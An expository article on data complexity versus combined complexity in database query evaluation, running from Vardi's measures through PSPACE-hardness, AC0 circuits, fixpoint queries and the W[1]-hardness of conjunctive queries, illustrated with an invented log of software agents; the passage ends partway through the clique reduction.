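# Data complexity and combined complexity: the cost of checking a short specification against a large object

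## Specifications, objects and the problem of checking one against the other

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether an object satisfies a specification. The object is a finite body of data, such as a database, a log or the long output of a program. The specification is a short formula that states a condition on the data. Database theorists call this problem query evaluation, since a yes-or-no query is a condition that the database either meets or fails.

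The cost of checking a specification against an object depends on the sizes of both, which usually differ greatly. A specification may have a few dozen symbols and the object millions of entries. Data complexity is the cost as a function of the object's size when the specification is fixed, and combined complexity is the cost when both count as input. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, distinguished the two in 1982.

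### From a log to relations

The standard way to make "object" precise comes from databases. In 1970, Edgar Codd proposed treating a table as a relation, meaning a set of rows whose order does not matter. Vardi, in his lecture slides *Database Queries*, counts this as one of the two ideas on which relational databases rest. The other is that a formula can serve as a query, which specifies what the user wants but not how to compute it. A relation has a fixed number of places, one for each column of the table. In the draft textbook *Database Theory*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) call a row together with the name of its relation a "fact", and treat a database as a set of facts. Logicians speak instead of a structure, meaning a set of elements with relations among them. For example, a graph is a structure whose elements are the nodes and whose single two-place relation lists the edges.

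A log becomes an object of this kind once somebody has chosen which relations to keep. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 software agents, programs that act on their own, which share 50,000 files. One part of the log records which agents messaged each other. The other part lists 200,000 events in order of time, and in each event one agent reads a file, writes to it, approves its deletion or deletes it.

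| Line in the log | Facts |
|---|---|
| Agent 12 sends agent 305 a message | Msg(a12, a305), Msg(a305, a12) |
| Event 4117: agent 12 approves the deletion of file 88 | By(e4117, a12), Approve(e4117, f88) |
| Event 4630: agent 305 deletes file 88 | By(e4630, a305), Delete(e4630, f88) |

Msg(x, y) holds when at least one message passed between x and y in either direction, so each pair appears in both orders. No agent writes to itself. The one-place relation Agent lists all 1,000 agents, including any that stayed silent and idle.

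Arenas and colleagues measure the size of a database by multiplying the number of rows in each relation by its number of columns and adding the results. Suppose 50,000 pairs of agents exchanged messages. Then Msg has 100,000 rows and 200,000 entries, By has 400,000 entries, the relations for the four kinds of event together have 400,000, and Agent has 1,000. The size of this object, n, is 1,001,000.

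That figure leaves out the order of the events. In logic, this order is an ordinary two-place relation, Before(e, e′), which holds when event e came earlier than event e′. A table of this relation would have about 20 billion rows, one for each pair of events. It is more practical to store the event numbers and compare two of them when needed.

The translation also loses information. A relation is a set, so Msg records a thousand messages between two agents the same way it records one, and it leaves out their wording. A specification can mention only what the relations record, so a checker that has only Msg cannot determine whether anybody sent a password. Real records reach this scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI-evaluation organisation METR on a hacking incident at the company Hugging Face, draws on a record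 of roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Two specifications

The first specification says that some three agents all exchanged messages with one another. As a formula:

∃x ∃y ∃z ( Msg(x, y) ∧ Msg(y, z) ∧ Msg(x, z) )

The sign ∃ means "there is some element", and ∧ means "and". The letters x, y and z are variables, which stand for elements of the object. A condition with one relation and no connectives, such as Msg(x, y), is an atomic condition. The formula needs no separate condition that the three agents are different. No agent writes to itself, so any x, y and z that satisfy all three conditions are distinct.

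A formula of this shape, which asks whether there are elements that satisfy a list of atomic conditions joined by "and", is called a conjunctive query. The language has no "or", "not" or "every", but Vardi identifies conjunctive queries with the most common queries in SQL, the standard language of commercial databases. Many such queries return a list of answers, such as all the matching triples of agents. Complexity theorists mostly study the yes-or-no form, because the time to print a long list would otherwise obscure the time needed to find out whether the list has any entries.

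The second specification says that every deletion has an earlier approval:

∀d ∀f ( Delete(d, f) → ∃a ( Approve(a, f) ∧ Before(a, d) ) )

Here ∀ means "for every element", and the arrow means "if … then", so "A → B" is shorthand for "not A, or B". The formula is a first-order sentence, which means that it is built from atomic conditions with "and", "or", "not", "some element" and "every element", and that a quantifier (∃ or ∀) governs each variable. Every yes-or-no conjunctive query is also a first-order sentence, but it uses only "and" and "some element".

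The formula requires less than a careless reading of the English might suggest. One approval of file 88 covers every later deletion of file 88, even if somebody restores the file in between, and an agent may approve its own deletion. A company that wants to prevent self-approval can add conditions with By that require two different agents, which makes the formula a few symbols longer.

No conjunctive query is equivalent to the second specification. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu prove in their textbook chapter *Conjunctive Queries* that conjunctive queries are monotonic, meaning that adding rows to the object never turns a "yes" into a "no". If certain elements satisfy all of a query's atomic conditions, the rows that make them do so are still there after the object has grown. But adding an unapproved deletion to a log in which every deletion has its approval changes the second specification from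 true to false, so it is not monotonic.

No first-order formula can express that two nodes of a graph are connected by some path, however long, a result that Vardi credits to Ronald Fagin. A formula can therefore state that a message could have travelled from agent 12 to agent 900 through at most three other agents, but not that it could have travelled through some chain of agents of unspecified length.

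Arenas and colleagues include variables, quantifiers and connectives in a formula's length, but not the names of relations. By this count, the first formula has length q = 14, and the second has length q = 15 once "not" and "or" replace the arrow. Each has k = 3 variables.

### Checking an object, and asking whether one exists

Model checking always terminates on a finite object. The simplest method works through the formula from the outside in. For "some element", the program tries each element and stops with "yes" if one works. For "every element", it stops with "no" if one fails. At an atomic condition, it checks whether the matching row is present. On the first specification, this means trying all values of x, y and z. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu give the same straightforward algorithm for conjunctive queries in general.

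The method requires a finite number of elements to try. Logic textbooks usually let quantifiers range over a universe that may be infinite, but Arenas and colleagues restrict them to elements that occur in the database or the formula, as is usual in database theory. This is why the invented log needs its Agent relation. If an agent appeared in no row, the quantifiers would not range over it, and a sentence about every agent would not cover it.

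Satisfiability is a different problem, where only the specification is given and the task is to decide whether any object satisfies it. Suciu (2018), in *Finite Model Theory*, compares the two problems by their inputs, which are a sentence for satisfiability and a sentence with a finite object for checking. Satisfiability is trivial for conjunctive queries because the answer is always yes. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu construct an object that satisfies the query by taking the constants it mentions, adding one new element and putting every possible row into every relation.

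Satisfiability is undecidable for first-order sentences, which means that no program gives the right answer on every input. For finite objects, this result is Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which Lanzinger (2024), in *Database Theory*, dates to 1950. It follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. For any program, one can write a first-order sentence whose finite models are complete records of the program's run. The sentence describes the first state, requires each later state to follow from the one before, and requires the last state to be a halt. Such a record exists only if the program halts, so a procedure that decided finite satisfiability would also decide the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

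Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2020), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq, A Constructive Approach to Finite Model Theory*, located the boundary between the decidable and undecidable cases in a computer-verified proof. They start from Post's correspondence problem, another undecidable problem, which asks whether some row of tiles from a given set, repeats allowed, reads the same along its upper and lower halves, where each half of a tile carries a string. They show that finite satisfiability is undecidable as soon as the vocabulary contains one relation with two or more places, so Msg alone is enough. With one-place relations only, the problem is decidable. Such relations only sort the elements into a limited number of kinds, and once there are enough elements of one kind, relative to the number of quantifiers in a sentence, adding more does not change whether the sentence is true. A search through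 small objects is therefore enough to decide whether the sentence is satisfiable.

With two-place relations, a program can search for an object that satisfies a sentence by model-checking all objects with one element, then all those with two, and so on. It finds a satisfying object if one exists, but otherwise runs forever without reporting that there is none. The finitely satisfiable sentences are therefore enumerable, but they are not decidable (*Finite Model Theory*, lecture slides, University of Washington, 2025). This means that no general tool can identify every first-order specification that no log could meet, although a program can always determine whether a given log meets a given specification.

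### Classes of cost

"Always comes to an end" is a weak promise, and complexity theory grades it. It sorts problems by how the time or memory that they need grows with the length of the input. Five classes matter here:

- LOGSPACE: problems solvable with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This is room for a fixed number of pointers into the input, and a pointer into a million entries takes 20 bits.
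- PTIME, or polynomial time: problems solvable in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square.
- NP: problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can verify in polynomial time, even if finding it may take much longer.
- PSPACE: problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long the computation runs.
- EXPTIME: problems solvable in a number of steps that is at most 2 raised to a polynomial in the input's length.

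Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that LOGSPACE is smaller than PSPACE and that PTIME is smaller than EXPTIME, so the classes are not all equal. But no one has proved a difference between any two neighbouring classes. The best-known conjecture in the field is that PTIME differs from NP, and most statements that a problem in NP "is hard" depend on it.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, in *Expressiveness and Complexity*, describe complete problems as the hardest in their class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Vardi uses the example of graph colouring, where no edge may join two nodes of the same colour. Deciding whether two colours suffice for a given graph is in PTIME,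 but deciding whether three suffice is NP-complete.

A problem in PTIME can still be infeasible in practice, because the exponent in its polynomial time bound may be large. On an input of size one million, a computer can handle the 10¹² steps of an n² algorithm, but no computer will ever complete the 10⁶⁰ steps of an n¹⁰ algorithm.

### One line against a million entries

Trying all values is a practical way to check some one-line specifications against an object with a million entries, but not others. For the approval sentence, it does far more work than necessary. The invented log has 251,000 elements (agents, events and files), so three nested loops over all of them make about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ rounds. A program can instead read the events once in order, keep a list of the files approved so far and look up each deleted file in that list, which takes about 200,000 steps.

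For the three agents, loops over the agents alone make 1,000³ rounds, or a billion, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds or minutes. If "three" is changed to "ten", the English sentence gets no longer, and the formula has ten variables, 45 atomic conditions and a length of 154, still tiny compared with n. But the loops now make 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ rounds, which would take some 30 trillion years at a billion rounds a second. This is only one crude method, and a cleverer program might be much faster, as the single pass is for the deletions.

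## Vardi's three measures of the cost of a query

At the end of the 1970s, database theorists had two results on the complexity of evaluating queries that seemed to conflict. Evaluating first-order queries was PSPACE-complete, but evaluating fixpoint queries was in PTIME, even though fixpoint queries can express everything that first-order queries can, and more. Together, the results seemed to imply that PTIME equals PSPACE, which hardly anyone believes. Vardi locates the mismatch in 1979 work by Ashok Chandra and David Harel. In 1981, he thought that the theory of relational queries was perhaps "not fully developed".

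A fixpoint query builds a relation in rounds. For example, a query that finds which agents in the log are connected by a chain of messages starts with an empty relation Reach. Each round adds the pair (x, y) if Msg(x, y) holds, or if there is some z such that Reach(x, z) already holds and Msg(z, y) holds. The query stops when a round adds no new pairs. Reach then contains exactly the connected pairs, however long the chains between them. No first-order formula can define this relation.

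In *Relational Queries Computable in Polynomial Time*, Immerman gives the argument for the polynomial bound, which he credits to Chandra and Harel. Let a be the number of columns in the relation and n the number of elements in the object. The relation can hold at most n^a rows, and every round except the last adds at least one row, so there are at most about n^a rounds. In each round, a program tries every combination of values for the columns and for the formula's b quantified variables, which takes n^(a+b) steps, times a factor of log n for bookkeeping. The whole evaluation therefore takes fewer than n^(2a+b+1) steps. For Reach, a is 2 and b is 1, so the bound is n⁶, which is polynomial, though an ordinary graph search is much faster.

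It is a polynomial only because a and b depend on the formula, which is fixed in this argument. In the proof of PSPACE-completeness, the formula is part of the input and can grow. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of complexity.

Complexity theory ordinarily measures the time or memory a computation needs as a function of the length of its whole input. For a database query, that length is the length of the data plus the length of the query, and Vardi gives 10⁹ + 100 as a typical value. He then asks whether an input of size 2·10⁹ + 100 or one of size 10⁹ + 200 is more challenging. Doubling the data, as in the first, nearly doubles the total length, while doubling the query, as in the second, increases it by about one ten-millionth.

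Nested loops give the opposite ranking. If the query has ten variables and the data a billion elements, the loops make 10⁹⁰ rounds. Doubling the number of elements multiplies that by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, while doubling the number of variables multiplies it by 10⁹⁰. A measure that adds the two lengths does not reflect this difference. As Krötzsch points out in *Complexity of Query Answering* (2016), it treats a two-kilobyte query on a two-terabyte database the same as a two-terabyte query on a two-kilobyte database.

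### Three sets of inputs

The remedy in Vardi (1982), in *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages*, was to study the influence of the data and the influence of the query separately. Complexity theorists identify a yes-or-no problem with a set, namely the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. For a specification language L, the three measures are the complexities of these sets:

- Combined complexity: the set of all pairs (S, B) in which S is a specification in L and B is an object that satisfies S.
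- Data complexity: for each specification S in L, the set of all objects B that satisfy S.
- Expression complexity: for each object B, the set of all specifications S in L that B satisfies.

*On the Complexity of Database Queries* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1997) defines combined and data complexity in this way, except that its queries return rows and the problem is to decide whether a given row is in the answer. Vardi asks whether the answer has any rows. Krötzsch considers both versions computationally equivalent to the plain yes-or-no version.

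Data complexity concerns infinitely many sets, one for each specification, while combined complexity concerns only one, so assigning data complexity to a class requires a convention. Lanzinger states the usual convention in his lectures: the data complexity of a language is in a class if the problem is in that class for every fixed specification. It is hard for a class if the problem is hard for that class for at least one fixed specification.

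Data complexity sets no limit on how much the costs of two queries may differ. In Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's formulation, data complexity is polynomial if every query Q has an algorithm that runs in time O(n^f(Q)), where f is a function from queries to whole numbers. The exponent can therefore be 3 for one query and 300 for another.

Vardi motivates the separation with two uses of data. Census data stays the same for ten years while analysts run many different queries on it, so they care about how complexity grows with the size of the query. A trading firm looking for price differences runs one query all day on constantly changing prices, so it cares about how complexity grows with the size of the data. Logs are used in both ways. A program that enforces the approval rule checks one sentence against a growing log, while an investigator after an incident asks new questions about a log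 that no longer changes.

Vardi first used the name "query complexity" for the cost with the object fixed, and many textbooks still do. He changed it to "expression complexity" because the measure depends on how the query is written. For example, the product of ten copies of a relation R can be written as R × R × … × R or as R¹⁰. Both express the same query, but the second is much shorter, so a cost measured against the length of the expression appears to grow faster in a language that allows such abbreviations. Data complexity is not affected in this way because the query is fixed.

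### One loop for each quantifier

The upper bounds for first-order sentences all come from the method of trying every element. Krötzsch (2016), in *Complexity of FO Query Answering*, writes this method as a short function that calls itself on each part of the formula. The function needs cases only for atomic conditions, "not", "and" and "some element", because "or" and "every" can be expressed with these. For example, "every x satisfies A" means that no x satisfies "not A".

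Nested quantifiers produce nested loops. Let q be the length of the sentence and n the size of the object, which is at least the number of elements. There are at most q subformulas and n^q combinations of elements, and searching for one row takes at most about n steps. Krötzsch multiplies these to get a running time of q·n^(q+1). This bound is loose, since only the quantifiers cause loops. A database course at the University of Washington (2013) gives the example of a query with four variables, which becomes four nested loops and takes O(n⁴) time.

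The memory bound is much smaller. The program stores its place in the sentence as a pointer of log q bits for each of at most q unfinished calls. It also stores the current element for each variable, at log n bits each, and uses another log n bits to search a table. The total is q·log q + (q + 1)·log n bits. For the approval sentence on the invented log, q = 15 and n = 1,001,000, so a pointer into the sentence takes 4 bits and a pointer into the object takes 20. Checking the million entries therefore takes 380 bits of memory, or less than 48 bytes.

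This formula gives bounds for all three measures. When the sentence is fixed, q is constant and the memory is proportional to log n, so the data complexity of first-order logic is in LOGSPACE. When the object is fixed, log n is constant and the memory grows slightly faster than q, which is well within PSPACE. When both vary, the memory is still polynomial in the length of the input, so the combined complexity is also in PSPACE.

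A program that runs in LOGSPACE may still take a long time. With c·log n bits of memory, it can pass through about n^c memory states before it has to stop or repeat itself. The constant c, which the definition of LOGSPACE ignores, can therefore be the exponent of the running time. Here c is roughly q.

### Constant depth for a fixed sentence

Checking a fixed sentence has a tighter upper bound than LOGSPACE, the parallel complexity class AC⁰. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit takes if all gates work in parallel. A problem is in AC⁰ if it has a circuit for each input size, the number of gates grows polynomially with that size, and the depth stays constant. Gates may have any number of inputs. A simple program must also be able to produce each circuit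 from the input size, so that answers can't be built into the circuits in advance.

Krötzsch turns a first-order sentence into such a circuit. The circuit has one input for every row the object could contain, set to 1 if the row is present. Each subformula has one gate for every way of filling its free variables, which are those that no quantifier inside the subformula governs. "Some element" becomes an OR gate and "every element" becomes an AND gate, each with one input per element.

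With 1,000 agents, the circuit for the query for three agents who all exchanged messages has a million inputs, one for each possible row of Msg. A layer of 10⁹ AND gates, one for each choice of x, y and z, tests the three atomic conditions. The next three layers have a million OR gates for "some z", a thousand for "some y" and one for "some x", which gives the answer, so the depth is four. With 2,000 agents, the circuit needs eight times as many AND gates, but the depth is still four because each quantifier adds one layer whatever the number of agents.

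AC⁰ is provably strictly smaller than LOGSPACE, and first-order checking is complete for AC⁰. Siebertz and Vigny (2024), in *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems*, accordingly describe the data complexity of first-order logic as constant parallel time. A circuit achieves this running time by spreading the work across many gates. The query for ten agents also has a circuit of small constant depth, but this construction gives it 10³⁰ gates in its widest layer.

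### Hardness with two elements

Could a cleverer method than nested loops bring the combined complexity down to polynomial time? Only if PTIME equals PSPACE. The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which the variables stand for "true" and "false" instead of elements. An example is

∀X ∃Y ( (X ∨ Y) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬Y) )

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true, because for either value of X one can give Y the opposite value. With the quantifiers in the other order, ∃Y ∀X, it is false, since no single Y is the opposite of both values. One can think of a game in which one player chooses values for the ∃ variables and tries to make the formula true, while an opponent chooses values for the ∀ variables. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

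To translate it into model checking, take an object with two elements, 0 and 1, and a relation True whose only row is 1. Replace each Boolean variable X by an element variable x, and each occurrence of X in the formula by True(x). The example becomes

∀x ∃y ( (True(x) ∨ True(y)) ∧ (¬True(x) ∨ ¬True(y)) )

Choosing the element 1 for x has the same effect as making X true, and choosing 0 is like making X false. Each quantifier ranges over two choices in both formulas, so the first-order sentence holds in the object exactly when the Boolean formula is true. Because the translation takes one pass through the formula, a polynomial-time checker for first-order sentences would decide every quantified Boolean formula in polynomial time, and therefore every problem in PSPACE.

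The construction fails if quantifiers range only over elements that occur in some row, because 0 occurs in none. Krötzsch fixes this by adding a second relation, False, whose only row is 0. He first rewrites the Boolean formula so that "not" appears only directly in front of variables, which does not make the problem easier. He then replaces ¬X with False(x), so the resulting sentence contains no negation. Alternation between "every" and "some" is therefore enough to make first-order checking hard, even without negation.

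The object in this proof never changes, so the proof also shows that first-order checking is PSPACE-complete in expression complexity, even with an object smaller than any real database. The same is true of many other languages, which may be why researchers, as Papadimitriou and Yannakakis remark, rarely distinguish expression complexity from combined complexity.

Conjunctive queries use only "some" and "and", and their combined complexity is lower. Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that it is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a list of elements, one for each variable, serves as a certificate, which a program checks by looking up each atomic condition. A reduction from three-colouring shows that it is NP-hard. The object has three elements, red, green and blue, and a relation Diff containing the six ordered pairs of different colours. The query has one variable for each node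 of the given graph and one condition Diff(x, y) for each edge. An assignment that satisfies the query is a colouring in which no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, so the query holds exactly when three colours suffice.

Here too the object is tiny and fixed, and the query is as long as the graph. According to Siebertz and Vigny, the problem becomes hard at two elements, but only if the relations have at least three columns, because with two elements and two columns it is in PTIME.

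### The exponential gap

Vardi found the same gap between data complexity and expression complexity in several query languages. In the table below, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are defined like NP and PSPACE, but with an exponential bound instead of a polynomial one.

| Language | What a sentence can do | Data complexity | Expression complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Quantify over elements | LOGSPACE | PSPACE |
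| Fixpoint | Also build a relation in rounds that only add rows | PTIME | EXPTIME |
| Existential second-order | Begin with "there is a relation such that" | NP | NEXPTIME |
| Partial fixpoint | Build a relation in rounds that may also remove rows | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |

The number of columns in a relation explains the last three rows of the table. A relation with a columns over n elements has at most n^a rows, which is polynomial in n when a is fixed. If a can grow with the formula, the relation can have 2^a rows even over two elements, and a formula needs only about a variables to mention it. A fixpoint query can then run for exponentially many rounds. In existential second-order logic, the relation at the start of the sentence is the certificate, so the certificate grows from polynomial to exponential size. A partial fixpoint query may go through up to 2^(n^a) versions of its relation,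 but a program has to store only the current version and a counter, so memory is the natural measure for it.

Mathematicians have proved that the two classes in each row differ, so these gaps do not depend on any conjecture. Vardi concludes that the characteristics of queries "matter much more than size of data".

That pattern holds for the languages in the table, but not for every query language. Conjunctive queries have data complexity in AC⁰, like all first-order queries, and their expression complexity is NP-complete. This gap is smaller than the usual one, and nobody has proved that NP differs from LOGSPACE, which contains AC⁰.

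Monadic second-order logic is a clearer exception. It extends first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of elements, but not over relations with two or more columns. One fixed sentence of this logic states that a graph has a three-colouring, meaning that three sets cover all the nodes and no edge joins two nodes in the same set. The logic's data complexity is therefore NP-hard. Yet Siebertz and Vigny give its combined complexity as PSPACE-complete, no higher than that of first-order logic. This is again due to the number of columns. A set takes n bits to store, one for each element, so x set variables take x·n bits, and no part of the formula appears in an exponent of the memory bound. The gap also shrinks or vanishes if one limits the number of variables in a query.

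### Fixpoint queries that need the large exponent

All the running times so far are upper bounds, so a large exponent may only mean that nobody has found a faster algorithm. Vardi ruled this out for fixpoint queries in 1982. As Papadimitriou and Yannakakis restate his result, there are fixpoint queries, of length polynomial in k, that can be evaluated in time n^k but not in time n^(k−1). The exponent therefore has to grow with the query, and the proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

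The idea behind such a proof is that a fixpoint query can describe the run of a computer. Immerman and Vardi independently proved that, on objects whose elements have an order, fixpoint queries express exactly the problems in PTIME. Immerman's proof takes a machine that runs for n^k steps and writes its run as a relation:

1. Use the n ordered elements as digits. A list of k elements then stands for a number between 0 and n^k − 1, which is enough to number every moment of the run and every memory cell that the machine can reach.
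2. Define a relation Cell(p, t, s), which holds when cell p contains the symbol s at time t. Here p and t are each lists of k variables, and the symbol also records whether the machine is at that cell and in what state.
3. In the first round, fill in the contents at time 0, which are the object itself.
4. In each later round, add the next moment. What a cell contains depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, and a short first-order formula can express this dependence.
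5. When no round adds anything new, check whether the machine ended in its accepting state.

The time hierarchy theorem implies that a machine can solve some problems in n^k steps that no machine can solve in n^(k−1). The machine for such a problem can be written as a fixpoint query. That query cannot be evaluated in time n^(k−1), because doing so would solve the problem in that time too.

For first-order queries, no one has proved that the exponent must grow with the sentence, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis explain why such a proof would be a major result. First-order checking is in PSPACE. If PTIME equals PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out, then first-order checking has an algorithm that is polynomial in the combined length of the sentence and the object, with one exponent for all sentences. A proof that the exponent must grow would therefore show that PTIME differs from PSPACE. The same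 proof for conjunctive queries would show that PTIME differs from NP. This obstacle does not arise for fixpoint queries, because their combined complexity is EXPTIME-complete and PTIME is already known to differ from EXPTIME.

### Whether n^q counts as tractable

Most database theorists have preferred data complexity, for reasons that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis set out. Queries are typically far shorter than databases, so it seems sensible to treat their length as fixed. Combined complexity doesn't account for this difference, and it groups first-order checking with problems that seem intractable. As a rule of thumb, the polynomial algorithms found for practical problems also tend to have small exponents. Together, these points suggest that a query language is tractable if its data complexity is in AC⁰ or PTIME.

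Papadimitriou and Yannakakis think that the rule of thumb fails here. The known algorithms for these languages run in time n^q, where q is the length of the query. Although q is much smaller than n, n is so large that even a small q gives a running time that "hardly qualifies as tractable". Immerman raised a similar concern in 1982, the year the measure was introduced. His paper characterising the polynomial-time queries remarked that queries which need polynomial time in the size of the database are usually impractical to run. Vardi came to share this concern, and his slides describe n^q as much worse than c^q·n^d with fixed c and d.

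For n = 10⁶ and q = 15, a running time of 2^q·n is about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ steps, which a computer finishes in a minute or so, while a running time of n^q is 10⁹⁰ steps. Both are exponential in q but polynomial in n for fixed q, so both count as polynomial time under data complexity.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had a precedent for hoping for the better kind of bound. Engineers who verify programs check a short formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, against a large finite-state program. Like first-order checking, this problem is PSPACE-complete in combined complexity. Yet it can be solved in time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the program, and practical verification tools developed from methods of this kind. PSPACE-completeness in combined complexity therefore does not by itself mean that the length of the specification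 must appear in the exponent of n.

Data complexity is useful to somebody who has already chosen a specification. If a check uses three nested loops over the log and the log doubles, the check takes eight times as long. Data complexity is much less useful for deciding what to check. The query for three agents and the query for ten agents are both in AC⁰, although trying all values is feasible only for the first. However, n^q describes the time needed to try all values, and a particular query may have a much faster method. The approval rule, for example, can be checked in a single pass through the events. The objection to data complexity therefore has full force only if some short queries have no such shortcut. For conjunctive queries, the evidence that some have none is W[1]-hardness, which rests on a conjecture, as any such evidence must until somebody separates PTIME from NP.

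## Query size as a parameter: why conjunctive queries are W[1]-hard

The NP-completeness of conjunctive query evaluation does not rule out a fast algorithm for short queries. The reduction from three-colouring produces a long query and a tiny object, whereas checking a log involves a short specification and a large object. An algorithm with running time 2^q·n would work very well for logs and would be consistent with NP-completeness, because it would still take exponential time on the long queries that the reduction produces.

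A reduction gives evidence that short queries are hard only if it keeps the query small and puts most of the input into the object. It must also start from a problem that seems to have no algorithm with a running time like 2^q·n. Parameterized complexity, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed in the 1990s, provides reductions and problems of this kind. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis applied it to queries in 1997.

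### Two forms of polynomial time

Parameterized complexity attaches a number k, the parameter, to every input of length n. The parameter can be the length of a query, the number of its variables or the size of a group that somebody is looking for. Two classes matter here:

- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c. Here f may be any computable function, but the exponent c must be the same for every k.
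- A problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in time n^f(k). For each fixed k this is a polynomial, but its exponent may grow with k.

Every FPT problem is also in XP. The table compares a typical FPT running time with a typical XP running time for n = 1,000,000, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| k | 2^k·n steps | Time | n^k steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 milliseconds | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
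| 3 | 8 × 10⁶ | 8 milliseconds | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 32 milliseconds | 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 1 second | 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10⁴³ years |
| 20 | 10¹² | 17 minutes | 10¹²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰³ years |

A parameter of 20 takes about as long with the first running time as a parameter of 2 does with the second. A problem in FPT can still be slow to solve, though, because f can grow very fast. If f(k) = 2^(2^k), the same computer takes 50 days for k = 5 and almost 600 million years for k = 6.

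For some problems, k need not appear in the exponent of the database size. Suppose we ask whether the invented log has eight agents such that every message had at least one of them as sender or recipient. Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cover. With 1,000 agents in the log, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ groups of eight to try. A faster algorithm reads the pairs in Msg one by one. When a pair contains none of the agents chosen so far, one of the two has to join the set, so the algorithm tries both options. The set is full after eight choices, so there are at most 2⁸ = 256 sequences of choices. Each takes one pass over the 100,000 rows of Msg, for about 26 million steps in total. Marx (2021), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, uses vertex cover as his example of an FPT problem and mentions that further techniques improve on 2^k.

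Nobody has found a comparable method for cliques. A clique is a group of nodes in which every two share an edge, so a clique in Msg is a group of agents who all exchanged messages with one another. Every known algorithm for finding a clique of size k in an arbitrary graph has a running time with k in the exponent of n.

Other problems are easier to place than clique. Vardi's fixpoint queries are in XP but provably not in FPT, because the exponent in their running time must grow with the query. Graph colouring, with the number of colours as the parameter, is not in XP unless PTIME equals NP, because it is already NP-complete with three colours. Flum and Grohe (2018) explain in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability, Definability, and Model Checking* that nobody knows how to prove that clique is outside FPT, even assuming that PTIME differs from NP.

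### Reductions that keep the parameter under control

In place of a proof, complexity theorists compare problems with one another, as they do for NP. A parameterized reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that turns each input x of A, with parameter k, into an input x′ of B, with parameter k′. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The answer for x′ is "yes" exactly when the answer for x is "yes".
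2. The algorithm runs in time f(k)·n^d, where n is the length of x and d is a constant.
3. The new parameter k′ is at most h(k), for some computable function h of the old parameter alone.

Suppose that B has an FPT algorithm with running time g(k′) times the c-th power of the length of x′, where g never decreases. Because the reduction has only f(k)·n^d steps in which to write x′, the length of x′ is at most f(k)·n^d. Running the reduction and then the algorithm for B therefore takes at most

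f(k)·n^d + g(h(k))·f(k)^c·n^(cd)

steps. The exponent of n is cd at most, whatever k is, so A is in FPT too. The third condition makes this work. If k′ could grow with n, then g(k′) could be exponential in n, and the bound would be worthless.

An ordinary polynomial-time reduction can fail in this way. One such reduction builds a new graph that joins every pair of agents who did not exchange messages. Eight agents form a clique in Msg exactly when no two of them share an edge in the new graph, which means that the other 992 agents are a vertex cover of it. The reduction is correct and quick, but it turns a search for a clique of eight into a search for a vertex cover of 992. The vertex cover algorithm then has to go through up to 2⁹⁹², or about 4 × 10²⁹⁸, sequences of choices, so vertex cover being in FPT does not help with clique.

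W[1] is the class of problems that have a parameterized reduction to the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true by setting exactly k of its variables to true. The formula must be a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins at most three variables or negated variables by "or".

Clique belongs to this class. Flum and Grohe use a variable X_a for each node a, which is true if a is in the clique. For every two nodes a and b without an edge between them, they add the clause ¬X_a ∨ ¬X_b, which forbids choosing both. If an assignment satisfies all the clauses and sets k variables to true, the k chosen nodes form a clique. For the invented log, this formula has 1,000 variables and 449,500 clauses, one clause for each pair of agents who never exchanged a message.

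Downey and Fellows proved the harder direction, that every problem in W[1] has a parameterized reduction to clique. Clique is therefore W[1]-complete, and the conjecture that FPT differs from W[1] is equivalent to the conjecture that clique is not in FPT. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique has a parameterized reduction to it.

### A clique as a query

For conjunctive queries, the reduction from clique is short. Take a graph and a number k. The object has the nodes of the graph as its elements and one relation, Edge, which lists each edge in both orders. The query is

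∃x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₖ ( Edge(x₁, x₂) ∧ Edge(x₁, x₃) ∧ … ∧ Edge(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) )

with one condition Edge(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every i smaller than j. It has k variables and k(k−1)/2 atomic conditions. For k = 3, with Msg as the relation, it is the query for three agents who all exchanged messages.

Suppose first that the graph has a clique of size k with nodes a₁ to aₖ, and let each xᵢ take the value aᵢ. Every two of these nodes share an edge, and Edge contains that edge in both orders, so the row required by each condition is present and the query holds.

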